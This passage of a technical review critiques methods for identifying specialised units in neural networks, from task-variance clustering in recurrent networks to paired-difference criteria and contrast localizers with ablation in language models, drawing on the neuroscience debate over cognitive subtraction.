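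Noise makes the comparison with the monkeys harder to judge. An experimenter can switch it off in a model but not in an animal, and it adds to both variances, which pulls the fractional score towards zero. A neuron with true variances of 0.04 and 0 has a score of 1, but if noise adds 0.02 to each variance, the score falls to (0.06 − 0.02)/(0.06 + 0.02) = 0.5. Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by merging 36 stimulus conditions into 4 and used shuffled trials to estimate the remaining noise, but noise could still account for some of the central peak.

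### From clusters to computations

A whole task is a coarse unit of analysis because a network may take in a stimulus, remember it, and then respond. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on 15 similar tasks and calculated each unit's variance separately for each task period. This separated units that a whole-task score could have grouped together. For example, one cluster varied during responses required as soon as a stimulus arrived, and another during responses made from memory.

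Driscoll and colleagues then studied the network's dynamics. With its inputs held constant, a recurrent network often settles into a fixed point, a pattern of activity that no longer changes. A network that has to remember a direction can use a ring of fixed points, one for each direction, so that its activity stays at the matching point after the stimulus ends. They call recurring structures of this kind dynamical motifs, and found that tasks with a common step often shared a motif.

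Removing clusters of units linked the variance scores to these motifs. In a network of 128 units, one cluster varied strongly during delayed responses. Normally, the ring that stored the direction lay in a part of the activity space that did not affect the output, then rotated into one that did when it was time to respond. Without the cluster, the network still processed the stimulus almost normally, but the ring barely rotated, and performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. Removing a cluster that varied during Anti stimuli barely affected the matching non-Anti task. In the other four examples, which concerned the two modalities, memory for categories and memory for directions, removal again mainly impaired tasks that used the relevant computation.

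These results explain why the damage is selective, which the 2019 study had left open. They also show how much the boundaries between clusters depend on the researcher's choices. Driscoll and colleagues used hierarchical clustering, which arranges units in a branching tree, and used the silhouette score to choose where to cut the tree. They call the resulting threshold arbitrary. For the two kinds of memory, they removed two neighbouring clusters together. Variance was enough to identify roughly the right units in these cases, but not the exact boundaries between functional groups.

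### The same measure in a model of economic choice

Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, used task variance in networks that were closer to biology. Each network had 256 neurons, of which 80% could only excite other neurons and 20% could only inhibit them. The networks learned from rewards instead of correct answers. In all five tasks, they had to choose the most valuable offer. In four of the tasks, the offers appeared together: two goods in different amounts, two goods with uncertain delivery, two bundles of goods, or three goods. In the fifth, two offers appeared one after the other.

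Battista and colleagues clustered the excitatory and inhibitory neurons separately. Across 20 networks, they consistently found neurons whose activity varied in every task and neurons whose activity varied mainly in one or two. Based on the fractional scores, the networks appeared to use largely the same neurons for the standard choice and the choice between bundles, but largely separate ones for the three-way and sequential choices.

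They tested the clusters by silencing each in one representative network. Silencing the cluster specialised for sequential choices impaired that task and largely spared the others. Silencing the three-way cluster selectively impaired three-way choices, and silencing the shared cluster caused severe deficits in all five tasks. The variance profiles thus correctly predicted whether the damage would be narrow or broad, though this was tested in only one of the 20 networks.

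*Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* (Pugavko, Maslennikov and Nekorkin, 2023) grouped neurons by their mean firing rates and had less clear-cut results. The study trained a network on 12 tasks, using 256 neurons that communicate through brief pulses. Some tasks depended heavily on one cluster, but for others, removing any of several clusters did similar damage. Removing the least specialised cluster had the largest effect, on every task but one. Mean activity and variance can pick out different neurons, but the networks differ in too many other ways to attribute the less clear-cut results to the measure.

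### High variance, low variance and use

Variance alone shows only that a unit's activity differs between trials. If removing the units that vary in a task harms that task and spares others, the network is much more likely to have been using that variation. The other tasks matter because removing any large group of units might make a network worse at everything. However, this evidence applies to whole clusters rather than individual units. Twelve clusters among at most 256 units contain up to about 21 units each on average, and removing a whole cluster would not reveal an unused unit within it.

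Driscoll and colleagues give a further reason to treat high variance in their networks as a sign that a unit matters for a task. Training penalised activity, so any departure from zero was probably useful. The training objective that Yang and colleagues describe for their main network has no such penalty, and their case depends more on the effects of removing units.

Low variance is harder to interpret. A unit with no task variance may be silent, in which case removing it does nothing, or it may be active at a constant level that other units depend on. For example, a unit that stays at 0.8 throughout every Anti trial and at 0 in all other tasks could make the network reverse the direction, yet its task variance would be zero in every task. It would fall below the cut-off of 0.001 and never enter a cluster, so removing each cluster in turn would not reveal its role.

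Task variance does not detect units whose activity is constant. Training penalizes constant activity too, so by the reasoning of Driscoll and colleagues these units are probably useful. Recording each unit's mean activity in every task, alongside its variance, would separate the silent units from the constantly active ones, and removing the latter would show whether the network needs them.

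## The paired-difference criterion: which units change when content is added

A unit that stays at the same level for every face has no variance to find, but it may still change when a face appears. To look for such changes, Pezeshki and colleagues applied a second criterion to the 100 top units of their network:

1. Feed the network a face corrupted by a digit, and record the activation of every top unit.
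2. Feed it the same digit alone, and record the activations again.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first, unit by unit. The result is the unit's relative activity for that pair.
4. Average over all pairs, and count every unit with an average above 0.7 as a face unit.

For unit j and N pairs, the score is

R_j = (1/N) Σₙ [h_j(fₙ & dₙ) − h_j(dₙ)]

where dₙ is the n-th digit and fₙ & dₙ is a face with that digit on it. A unit that gives 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0 on three corrupted faces and 0.1, 0 and 0.2 on the three digits has a difference of 0.8 each time, so it passes.

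The threshold is high. Activations lie between 0 and 1, so a unit can pass only if it averages above 0.7 with the face and below 0.3 without it. A unit that rests at 0.35 on digits can rise by at most 0.65, so it fails. A unit that is 0 for every digit and 1 for two out of three faces scores 0.67 and also fails.

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so shuffling the digits among the pairs would leave R_j unchanged. The matching helps because it puts the same digits in both sets. Without it, a unit that responds to sevens could score well just because one set had more sevens. Which digit goes with which face matters only if a researcher looks at the individual differences or their spread.

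### Changes that a signed average hides

Some units are less active when the input contains the concept than when it doesn't, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) call an encoded absence in *What is Missing?*. A unit can behave this way if it has a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept and some other input that keeps it active the rest of the time.

Hesse and colleagues looked for encoded absences in trained image classifiers. For each channel in the last layer before the classification, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. In the classifier VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 before the change. It fell to 0.94 with patches chosen because they activated the channel least, and to 2.68 with random patches. Pasting in almost any patch therefore lowers the activation by about 0.30, and the remaining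 1.74 of the larger drop depends on what the patch shows. A rule that keeps only large positive differences would discard channels whose activation falls when certain content is added.

A unit whose activation is near 0 on the digit alone can barely decrease when the face is added, so finding the units that a face suppresses requires pairs whose shared content activates those units. Measuring the weighted sum before the nonlinear function avoids this problem because the sum can fall below 0. Hesse and colleagues used this sum when they searched for the inputs that suppress a unit most.

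Other units rise for some faces and fall for others. If a unit gives 0.5 on every digit, 0.9 when half of the faces are added and 0.1 when the other half are, its relative activity averages 0, although it separates the two groups of faces perfectly. Absolute values prevent this cancellation. Roxlo and Reece (2018), in *Opening the black box of neural nets*, used them on a network that classifies particle collisions from 19 measurements. They replaced one measurement with another value from the data, took the absolute change in a neuron's output, averaged it over many collisions and divided by the neuron's standard deviation σ_j. The same score for an added face would be

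A_j = (1/σ_j) (1/N) Σₙ |h_j(fₙ & dₙ) − h_j(dₙ)|.

The drawback of averaging absolute changes is that changes unrelated to faces no longer cancel out. A unit that shifts up or down by 0.2 with the photograph's lighting has a mean absolute change of 0.2, even if its mean signed change is 0. An absolute score therefore needs a baseline, such as the average absolute change when the added picture shows something other than a face. The random patches gave Hesse and colleagues such a baseline.

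### Pure insertion

The difference can be credited to the face only if the digit has the same effect on the network whether or not a face is present. Keyvanrad, Pezeshki and Homayounpour (2013) make this assumption explicit in *Deep Belief Networks for Image Denoising*, a companion paper in which the added content is random noise. They argue that units representing the image should have the same activation for a clean image and its noisy copy, so the units that change must represent the noise. They set a threshold of 0.9 by hand, counted every top unit with an average relative activity above it as a noise unit, and replaced each noise unit's value with its average over clean images.

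The reconstructed digits were cleaner, with mean squared error falling from 0.0966 for the noisy images to 0.0329 after the replacement. But most of the improvement came from passing the images through the network and back, which reduced the error to 0.0416 with no units altered. Resetting the noise units contributed 0.0087 of the total reduction of 0.0637, or about 14%. This is evidence that the selected units carried some of the noise, but not that the other units' activations stayed the same when noise was added. To test that, Keyvanrad and colleagues could have compared those activations directly on clean and noisy copies of the images, or reported the error for clean images passed through the same network.

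The assumption is much older than neural networks. Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015), in *Donders is dead*, trace it to the nineteenth-century physiologist Franciscus Donders, who compared how long people take to make a simple response with how long they take when they must also choose between responses. He took the extra time to be the duration of the choice. In early brain imaging, researchers likewise added a mental process to a task, subtracted the brain activity measured without it, and attributed the rest to the added process. Friston and Price (2011), in *Modules and brain mapping*, describe that attribution as "our first misconception". It is valid only under pure insertion, meaning that the added process neither changes the existing ones nor sets off new ones.

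In *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996), Friston, Price and others had already criticised the assumption. They argued that it does not hold for the way the brain carries out mental processes, and that researchers could test it with a factorial design, in which two components are each present or absent in every combination. Their experiment combined recognising an object with retrieving the sound of its name. Retrieving a name did not by itself activate the inferotemporal region, which is involved in recognising objects, but it strongly altered that region's response to objects. Subtraction would therefore have given different answers about name retrieval depending on whether the person was also looking at an object.

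A factorial test of a hidden unit needs four inputs: a blank image, a face alone, a digit alone, and the face with the digit. The interaction is the difference between two differences:

I_j = [h_j(face & digit) − h_j(digit)] − [h_j(face) − h_j(blank)].

The first bracket is the relative activity from 2013, and the second is the effect of adding the same face to a blank image. Pure insertion requires I_j to be zero. Pezeshki and colleagues already had three of the four inputs, and the fourth, a blank image, is easy to make, although a network that was not trained on blank images may respond to one oddly. An alternative closer to the training data is to combine each of two faces with each of two digits and check whether swapping the faces has the same effect with both digits.

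Brain researchers have disagreed about whether the full factorial design is worth the effort. The dispute concerned functional localisers, short separate scans that find, for example, a person's face-responsive region before the main experiment. Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues, in *A critique of functional localisers*, objected that a localiser often amounts to a few conditions taken from an implicit factorial design. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and Conquer*, replied that testing hypotheses in a handful of regions instead of tens of thousands of points gives far more statistical power. Friston and Henson (2006), in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, pointed out that an ordinary analysis restricted to the same regions has the same power, and that a separate localiser assumes a region's selectivity is the same in every context. They also quoted an argument by Saxe and colleagues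 that extra conditions use up scanning time needed for the important ones. This is a real constraint with human volunteers, but it matters little for a network, which can process another few thousand images in seconds.

Brain researchers still use subtraction. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer on measuring brain activity with light, recommends it as a starting point and notes that several different control conditions give more confidence than one. The same advice would apply to the 2013 experiment, which compared the corrupted face with only one control.

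### A face under a digit

Pure insertion is doubtful for these images even before the network processes them, because the two images in a pair differ in more than the presence of a face. A digit alone is a set of bright strokes on a dark background. Putting a face behind it replaces that background, so the edge of a stroke that stood out against black may nearly vanish against a bright forehead. The digit also hides part of the face.

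Adding content also changes total brightness. Suppose a unit reads 1,000 pixels directly, with a weight of 0.01 on each and a bias of −3. The digit sets 100 pixels to 1 and leaves the rest at 0, so the weighted sum plus bias is −2 and the activation is 0.12. A face with an average brightness of 0.5 then fills the other 900 pixels. The sum rises to 2.5 and the activation to 0.92, which gives a relative activity of 0.80. The unit passes as a face unit, but a photograph of a wall with the same average brightness would produce the same activation. Putting the digit on equally bright pictures of other things would show that the unit responds to brightness rather than faces.

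Interactions can also arise inside a unit whose inputs are added together. The table shows two invented units with the activation function σ from the deep belief network. In the first, the bias is −2, the face adds 4 and the digit adds 3. In the second, the bias is −6, and the face and the digit each add 4.

| | Blank | Face | Digit | Both | Face added to blank | Face added to digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
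| First unit | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Second unit | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

The first unit responds strongly to a face on its own. It fails the 2013 test because the digit has already raised its activation most of the way to the maximum. The second unit barely responds unless a face and a digit are both present, yet it passes with a score of 0.76 and gets the label "face unit".

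For both units, adding the face raises the total by 4 whether or not the digit is there, so the interaction comes entirely from the curve of σ. Henson (2011), in *A comment on Sternberg (2011)*, raises a related problem for factorial designs in brain imaging. If the measurement and the processes being measured can both be nonlinear, even an interaction in which an effect reverses direction does not establish whether one module or several are at work. A researcher studying a network can avoid part of this problem by reading the total before σ acts on it, but this removes only the last curve and leaves those in the layers below. The total can also be the wrong quantity to look at, because the next layer receives the activation, and the second unit's activation does signal the combination.

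Tests on larger networks show that interactions between objects are normal. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, presented objects to the classifier VGG-16, alone and together, and plotted each unit's response to the group against the sum of its responses to the members. If responses added up, the slope would be 1. In a late layer it was 0.60 for two objects and 0.42 for three, closer to the 1/2 and 1/3 that averaging would give.

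Averaging would be fatal to the 2013 threshold. If a unit's response to a face with a digit is the mean of its responses to the two alone, its relative activity is

½[h(face) + h(digit)] − h(digit) = ½[h(face) − h(digit)],

which can never exceed 0.5. Even a unit at 1 for every face and 0 for every digit would fail. Real networks don't follow the rule closely enough for a researcher to correct for it, however. Mocz, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple visual objects are represented differently*, examined the higher layers of five image classifiers and found that, depending on the layer, only 5–35% of units had a slope between 0.45 and 0.55. About 75% of the measured points in a human object-recognition area did. An average slope near 0.5 can thus conceal many units that combine objects in quite different ways.

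Face cells in monkeys show how much the result can depend on the arrangement of the pictures. Bao and Tsao (2018), in *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*, recorded from cells in a face-selective region while the animals saw a face and another object side by side or one above the other. They described the response to a pair as a weighted average:

R_pair = w R_face + (1 − w) R_object.

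Subtracting R_object from both sides gives R_pair − R_object = w(R_face − R_object). The paired difference is therefore the cell's true preference for faces multiplied by w, which depends partly on the display. When the face was on the side of the visual field opposite the recorded hemisphere, the median weight was between 0.84 and 0.96 at all five contrast levels. With the face on the other side, it rose from 0.21 for a faint face beside a strong object to 0.78 for a strong face beside a faint object. On a scale from 0 to 1, a cell with those median weights that responded 1 to a face alone and 0 to an object alone would pass a threshold of 0.7 at every contrast level in the first arrangement, but in the second only when a strong face appeared beside a faint object.

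In the 2013 images the digit lies on top of the face, so these weights can't be carried over. R_j reflects both a unit's preference for faces and how strongly the digit competes with the face. That is acceptable for finding units that still respond to a face under a digit, which is close to what Pezeshki and colleagues wanted. But R_j would be a poor guide to how those units behave on photographs without digits.

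### Two parts of one variance

The two criteria measure different parts of a unit's total variance. Write m₁ and V₁ for a unit's mean and variance on inputs with a face, and m₀ and V₀ on inputs without one. For an equal mixture of the two, the formula given earlier becomes

total variance = ½(V₁ + V₀) + ¼(m₁ − m₀)².

The variance criterion uses one of the variances in the first part, and the paired difference uses m₁ − m₀, which determines the second part. (If a share p of the inputs contains a face, the weights become p and 1 − p in the first part and p(1 − p) in the second.) The correspondence is not exact in the 2013 experiment because Pezeshki and colleagues measured variance on clean faces and relative activity on corrupted ones.

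Neither criterion relates the two parts to each other. A common way to do so is d-prime, the difference of means divided by a typical spread:

d′ = (m₁ − m₀) / √[½(V₁ + V₀)].

The square of d′ is four times the ratio of between-group variance to within-group variance. With N inputs in each group, the ordinary t-statistic is about d′√(N/2). It ranks units in the same order as d′, but it grows with the number of inputs, so a unit with a negligible d′ of 0.1 reaches a t of 5 with 5,000 inputs per group. This makes d′ more useful than a significance test for choosing units. However, a unit whose activation goes from 0.010 to 0.011 with almost no spread gets a very large d′, even though the change may not affect anything downstream.

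A paired t-statistic divides the mean difference by the spread of the individual differences and multiplies the result by √N. Unlike d′, it depends on which digit is paired with which face. If a unit gives 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on four digits, and 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on the same digits with faces added, d′ is only 0.45, because the digits cause most of the spread. But every paired difference is 0.1, so the effect of adding a face is small and perfectly consistent.

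### Six invented units

The following units are invented. Each row gives a unit's activations on four clean faces, on four digits, and on the same digits placed on those faces.

| Unit | Faces | Digits | Digits on faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 1, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.9, 1, 0.9, 1 |
| B | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 |
| C | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 |
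| D | 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.9, 1, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1 |
| E | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 |
| F | 1, 1, 1, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0.2 |

Their scores are below. The absolute change is the average size of the difference within a pair, not divided by the unit's standard deviation. The d′ score compares the last two columns of activations.

| Unit | Variance on faces | Variance on digits | Relative activity | Absolute change | d′ |
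|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 18 |
| B | 0.16 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| D | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | −0.90 | 0.90 | −18 |
| E | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| F | 0.12 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3.3 |

With the 2013 thresholds, the variance criterion selects B, C, E and F as face units and C as a digit unit. Relative activity selects A and F as face units. F is the only face unit that both criteria select. Most faces turn it on, but one face does not.

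Unit A averages 0.95 on faces and is near 0 on digits. It is the clearest face detector of the six, but it fails the variance criterion because its response to faces is so consistent. Any unit with a mean m that high must fail, since its variance cannot exceed m(1 − m). When a digit is present, Unit D carries the same information with the opposite sign. It appears on neither list, although its absolute change and the magnitude of its d′ are as large as A's.

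Unit C's activation varies across both faces and digits. Its response to a corrupted face is the average of its responses to the two parts. Since faces and digits activate it equally on average, its relative activity is 0. Unit E also scores 0 because its rises and falls cancel, as C's do. But E gives the same value for every digit, so the variance on digits distinguishes the two units.

Unit A barely helps to tell one face from another. Units B and E, which are not picked out by relative activity, divide the four faces into two groups. A list based on relative activity alone could therefore favour units that detect a face over the units needed for face recognition.

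To test for identity directly, the researcher could use pairs that keep the digit fixed and replace one person's face with another's, with pose and lighting as constant as possible. If the two faces are independent draws, the average squared difference is twice the unit's variance across faces under that digit, which turns the variance criterion into a paired comparison. The average squared difference would be 0.32 for B and E, but only 0.005 for A. This comparison would also detect units that respond to the details of a face only when a digit is on top of it.

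## Contrast localizers in language models

Researchers now use contrast localizers to search language models for specialised units. The method runs a model on many inputs from each of two conditions, a target and a control, scores every unit by how much more strongly it responds to the target, and selects the highest-scoring units. The idea comes from functional localizers in brain imaging. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) ran 18 language models on the stimuli that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas.

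### From 480 strings to a list of units

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of a few thousand numbers for each token. The list passes through a stack of blocks, and each block adds its own result to what the earlier blocks left there. AlKhamissi and colleagues treat each of these numbers, after each block, as a separate unit. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 blocks and 4,096 numbers per token, so it has 131,072 units. The search has four steps:

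1. Feed the model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, cutting every input to at most 12 tokens.
2. Record the size of each unit's activation at the last token, ignoring its sign.
3. Compare the two sets of activations for each unit with Welch's t-test, a version of the t-test that does not assume equal spreads.
4. Rank all units by t and keep the top 1%, or 1,310 units in LLaMA-3-8B.

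The score for unit j is

t_j = (m_S − m_N) / √(s_S²/240 + s_N²/240),

where m and s are the unit's mean and standard deviation on sentences (S) and non-words (N). A unit that averages 1.2 on sentences and 1.0 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.4 on both, has a t of about 5.5. Because the two groups are equal in size, this is in effect a ranking by d′.

Sentences and non-word strings are not strictly matched pairs, because no sentence is paired with a particular string. They also differ in more than grammar and meaning. Tokenizers usually break made-up words into several pieces, so the 12-token limit probably cuts many non-word strings short, leaving a fragment of a word as the last token. A unit that responds to common whole words could score well without being specific to sentences. As with the face and the digit, attributing the difference to language assumes pure insertion.

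AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the selected units on new material. Language areas in the human brain respond most to sentences, less to scrambled real words or to sentences with nonsense content words, and least to scrambled nonsense words. On average across ten models, the selected units showed a similar pattern, while random units did not. The selected units also responded more to ordinary language than to equations, computer code or random characters. These results make it less likely that a simple preference for real words fully explains the units' responses.

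### Removing the language units

To find out whether the models used these units, AlKhamissi and colleagues set them to zero in ten models and measured performance on three collections of language tests. SyntaxGym and BLiMP test grammar, and GLUE tests broader understanding. For comparison, the researchers also set the same number of randomly chosen units from the rest of the model to zero, repeating this three times.

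The table gives the average score on the three collections for five of the models, and the mean for all ten, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Intact | 0.125% selected | 0.125% random | 1% selected | 1% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 69.5 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 77.7 | 54.9 | 77.3 | 41.0 | 76.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.7 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
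| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 70.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Mean of ten | 73.3 | 61.0 | 73.1 | 44.8 | 70.9 |

Removing the top 0.125% of units lowered the models' scores by about 12 points on average, while removing random units lowered them by 0.3. In Gemma-2B, 0.125% is 46 units, and removing them lowered its BLiMP score from 81% to 56% (guessing gives 50%). But LLaMA-3.1-8B lost less than 2 points when the same fraction was removed, so not every model depends on a small set of critical units.

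The damage from the 1% ablation was severe enough to see in the models' writing. AlKhamissi and colleagues show how five of the models continued the words "The quick brown fox". All five produced the familiar phrase about the lazy dog when intact, but Mistral-7B mostly repeated the word "fool" after the ablation.

These results show that the models depend on the selected units, but not that the units are specialised for language. Showing specialisation would require the models to keep some other ability after losing the units. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not find such an ability, because a model that can no longer process language fails every task posed in words. A person with damage to the language areas can still do arithmetic from written symbols, but a language model receives all its input through the same stream of tokens.

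### Units that matter for everything

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, argue that the localizer may have found something else entirely. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. These outlier units are so important that merely recording their values less precisely ruins a model's performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a method based on activation differences is prone to select them because all their activations are large. Setting them to zero would then wreck the model whether or not they had anything to do with language. (The choice of zero makes this worse, since it may be a value that the unit almost never takes.)

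AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked the units by t, which weakens one step of this argument because large activations alone do not put a unit on the list. A unit with large activations tends to have large differences between conditions, but it also tends to have a large spread, and t divides the difference by the spread. Suppose one unit averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4, and another averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If sentences raise the first by 1 and the second by 0.05, both have a d′ of 0.25 and a t of about 2.7.

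However, an outlier unit can still get onto the list if its activation differs consistently between sentences and non-words, even by a small fraction of its usual value. Some outliers probably meet this condition, since sentences and non-words differ in many ways. One or two might be enough to cause much of the damage, and a random sample of 0.125% of units would usually miss them.

Removing a random 0.5% of Gemma-2B's units lowered its average score by less than a point, but removing a random 1% lowered it by more than 9. The other nine models lost between 0.5 and 2.9 points at 1%. One of the three random samples may have included a unit that Gemma-2B cannot do without, which would explain the sudden drop.

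A researcher can separate the two explanations by comparing the damage across tasks, as Yang and colleagues did with their clusters. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) made this comparison between Chinese and English in 17 models, ranking units by activation times gradient instead of by a contrast. Overall, removing the units for one language hurt that language more than the other in every model. But when the two languages were tested separately, only the Chinese effect was reliable in all 17, and the asymmetry between the languages reversed under a different measure of importance. Some of the structure was specific to a language, but the results depended heavily on how the units were ranked.

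### Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

A narrower contrast leaves fewer irrelevant differences for units to respond to. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) used the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, with 1,000 sentence pairs each. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical, as in "these dogs bark" and "these dogs barks". For each phenomenon, the researchers compared activations at the last token, used the same test as AlKhamissi and colleagues, and kept the top 1% of units in each of seven models with between 1.5 and 7.2 billion parameters.

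They first checked whether the method would find the same units twice by splitting each phenomenon's pairs into two halves, running the search on each, and comparing the lists. Averaged across the models, the two lists shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, while two random lists would share 1%. When they split the pairs into five groups of 200 and counted only units found in all five, the overlap still ranged from 21% to 84%.

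They then selected units using one half of the pairs, set those units to zero, and tested the model on the other half. The model was correct on a pair if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 points when a random 1% of units were set to zero.

Losses differed widely between models. Gemma-3-4B lost 20.91 points and Mistral-7B lost 12.72, while DeepSeek-7B lost only 0.76, less than the average loss from random units. The other four lost between 3.92 and 5.54. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average loss would be 3.9 points. So the method generally found stable units, but the models varied greatly in how much they depended on them.

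Phenomena with more consistent lists of units also did not have significantly larger drops in accuracy (the correlation was 0.16). A unit can respond differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences every time without contributing much to the model's choice between them.

The advantage of selected units over random ones also depends on how many units are ablated and what replaces their activations. With 0.5% of units removed, the drops were 5.34 points for selected units and 0.97 for random ones. With 5% removed, they were 15.17 and 12.72, so most of the damage no longer depended on which units were removed. With 1% removed, the gap shrank from about 6 points to 2 when Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced the activations with an overall mean instead of zero.

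### Shared units for agreement

Separate lists of units for each phenomenon can be compared to see whether related rules of grammar use the same units. In English, the clearest groups involved agreement, where the form of one word depends on another. Pairs of phenomena that tested agreement between determiners and nouns, such as "this dog" and "these dogs", shared 69% of their units on average, compared with 40% for agreement between subjects and verbs and 23% for agreement between pronouns like "herself" and the words they refer to.

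Phenomena from any two of these three kinds of agreement also shared 15% to 23% of their units, while agreement phenomena shared only 6% to 8% with other kinds of grammar. Several other categories in BLiMP had little internal overlap, so the models do not seem to organise their units by the categories linguists use.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether agreement units simply respond to anything odd in a sentence. They made a new contrast by replacing a noun or verb in a grammatical sentence with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to these substitutions had a 13.33% overlap with the agreement units. They conclude that the agreement units mainly capture grammar, because the overlap between different kinds of agreement is somewhat higher. But 13.33% is also about twice the overlap between agreement and other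 grammatical phenomena, so a fair number of the agreement units may respond to unexpected words rather than to grammatical errors.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues located units for subject–verb agreement in Gemma for many languages and compared the lists. Across 1,586 pairs drawn from 57 languages, languages with more similar grammars tended to share more units (a rank correlation of 0.46). The overlap ranged from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to none for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. Shared vocabulary between related languages could account for part of the correlation, but units that mattered equally for everything would not produce this pattern.

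### How far relabelling answers the outlier objection

Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether some units have such large or variable activations that they would rank highly for any contrast, even a meaningless one. They took only the grammatical sentences for each phenomenon, randomly relabelled half of them as ungrammatical, and searched for units in two separate halves of this material. The two lists shared 1.03% of their units, almost exactly the 1% expected by chance.

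This shows that the high overlap in the real data comes from a real difference between the two kinds of sentence. It also rules out the simplest form of the outlier objection, that units with large activations make every list regardless of the contrast. But the t-test makes this outcome likely anyway. With random labels, no unit has a true difference between the conditions, and because t adjusts for scale, an outlier is about as likely to score high as any other unit.

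An outlier that does respond to grammatical errors, but only slightly, is more worrying. Random labels would remove its advantage, and the real labels would put it on both lists, so the relabelled control wouldn't distinguish it from a specialised grammar unit. The control also involves no ablation, so it can't show whether the drop of 7.61 points came from hundreds of grammar units or from a few units that the model needs for everything.

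On average, phenomena from different categories shared at most about 10% of their units, so units common to all phenomena can make up only a small part of most lists. No unit was on all 67 lists in any model, but one unit in Gemma was on 52, and the ablations also impaired Gemma more than any other model. That unit could be an outlier or a general detector of odd sentences. Removing it alone, and then removing each list without it, would show how much of the damage comes from losing that unit. Comparing the selected units with random units of similar size would test the objection more broadly.

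### Reasoning and social understanding

AlKhamissi and colleagues tried localizers for two other abilities, with much weaker results. They based the reasoning localizer on the brain's "multiple demand" network, which is more active during harder tasks. The target condition was 100 addition and subtraction problems with numbers between 100 and 200, and the control was 100 problems with numbers between 1 and 20. For theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe or want, they compared ten stories about a person with a false belief to ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign, which also misrepresents the world but is not a person's belief.

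AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the top 1% of units from ten models and tested them on four-option mathematics questions and on questions about where a character would look for an object. On average across their published results, removing the mathematics units lowered scores by 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 for random units. Removing the theory-of-mind units lowered scores by 4.9 points, compared with 4.8 for random units. The researchers point to a few models in which the selected units mattered more. For instance, removing the selected 2% of units from Mistral-7B-Instruct reduced accuracy on false-belief questions from 79% to 40%, while removing random units reduced it to 67%.

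Results from some of the models provide little evidence about specialised units. Falcon-7B-Instruct answered 24.75% of the mathematics questions correctly before ablation, which is no better than guessing. On the social questions, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy for false beliefs fell from 51% to 18% after either ablation, while its accuracy for true beliefs rose from 86% to at least 97%. The ablated model was probably just naming the object's real location more often, which is the right answer when the character knows where the object is.

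Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the search on a larger scale in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, using 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They used three sets of test questions for each localizer and compared the top 1% of units with 15 random samples and with the 1% least activated by the task.

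Removing the top units did not do significantly more harm than removing the others on any of the six tests. On one mathematics test, removing the bottom units did significantly more harm than removing the top or random ones. On all three social tests, removing the units from the mathematics localizer caused a larger drop in performance than removing those from the social localizer. AlKhamissi and Schrimpf, two of the four researchers on this paper, had also worked on the original study, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the failure.

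Jamaa and colleagues describe the bottom units as those with the lowest activation during the task. If that means the lowest score on a signed ranking, these units respond more to the control condition, like unit D in the earlier example, and are not inactive. Units that respond more to easy sums could well be useful for mathematics, so the result for the bottom units may be less strange than it looks.

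The mathematics localizer's effect on social tasks is harder to dismiss. Removing units specialised for calculation should do little harm to performance on questions about beliefs, so the localizer seems to have found units of more general importance. This is close to what Hanna and colleagues suspected of the language localizer.

### Ten stories or a hundred

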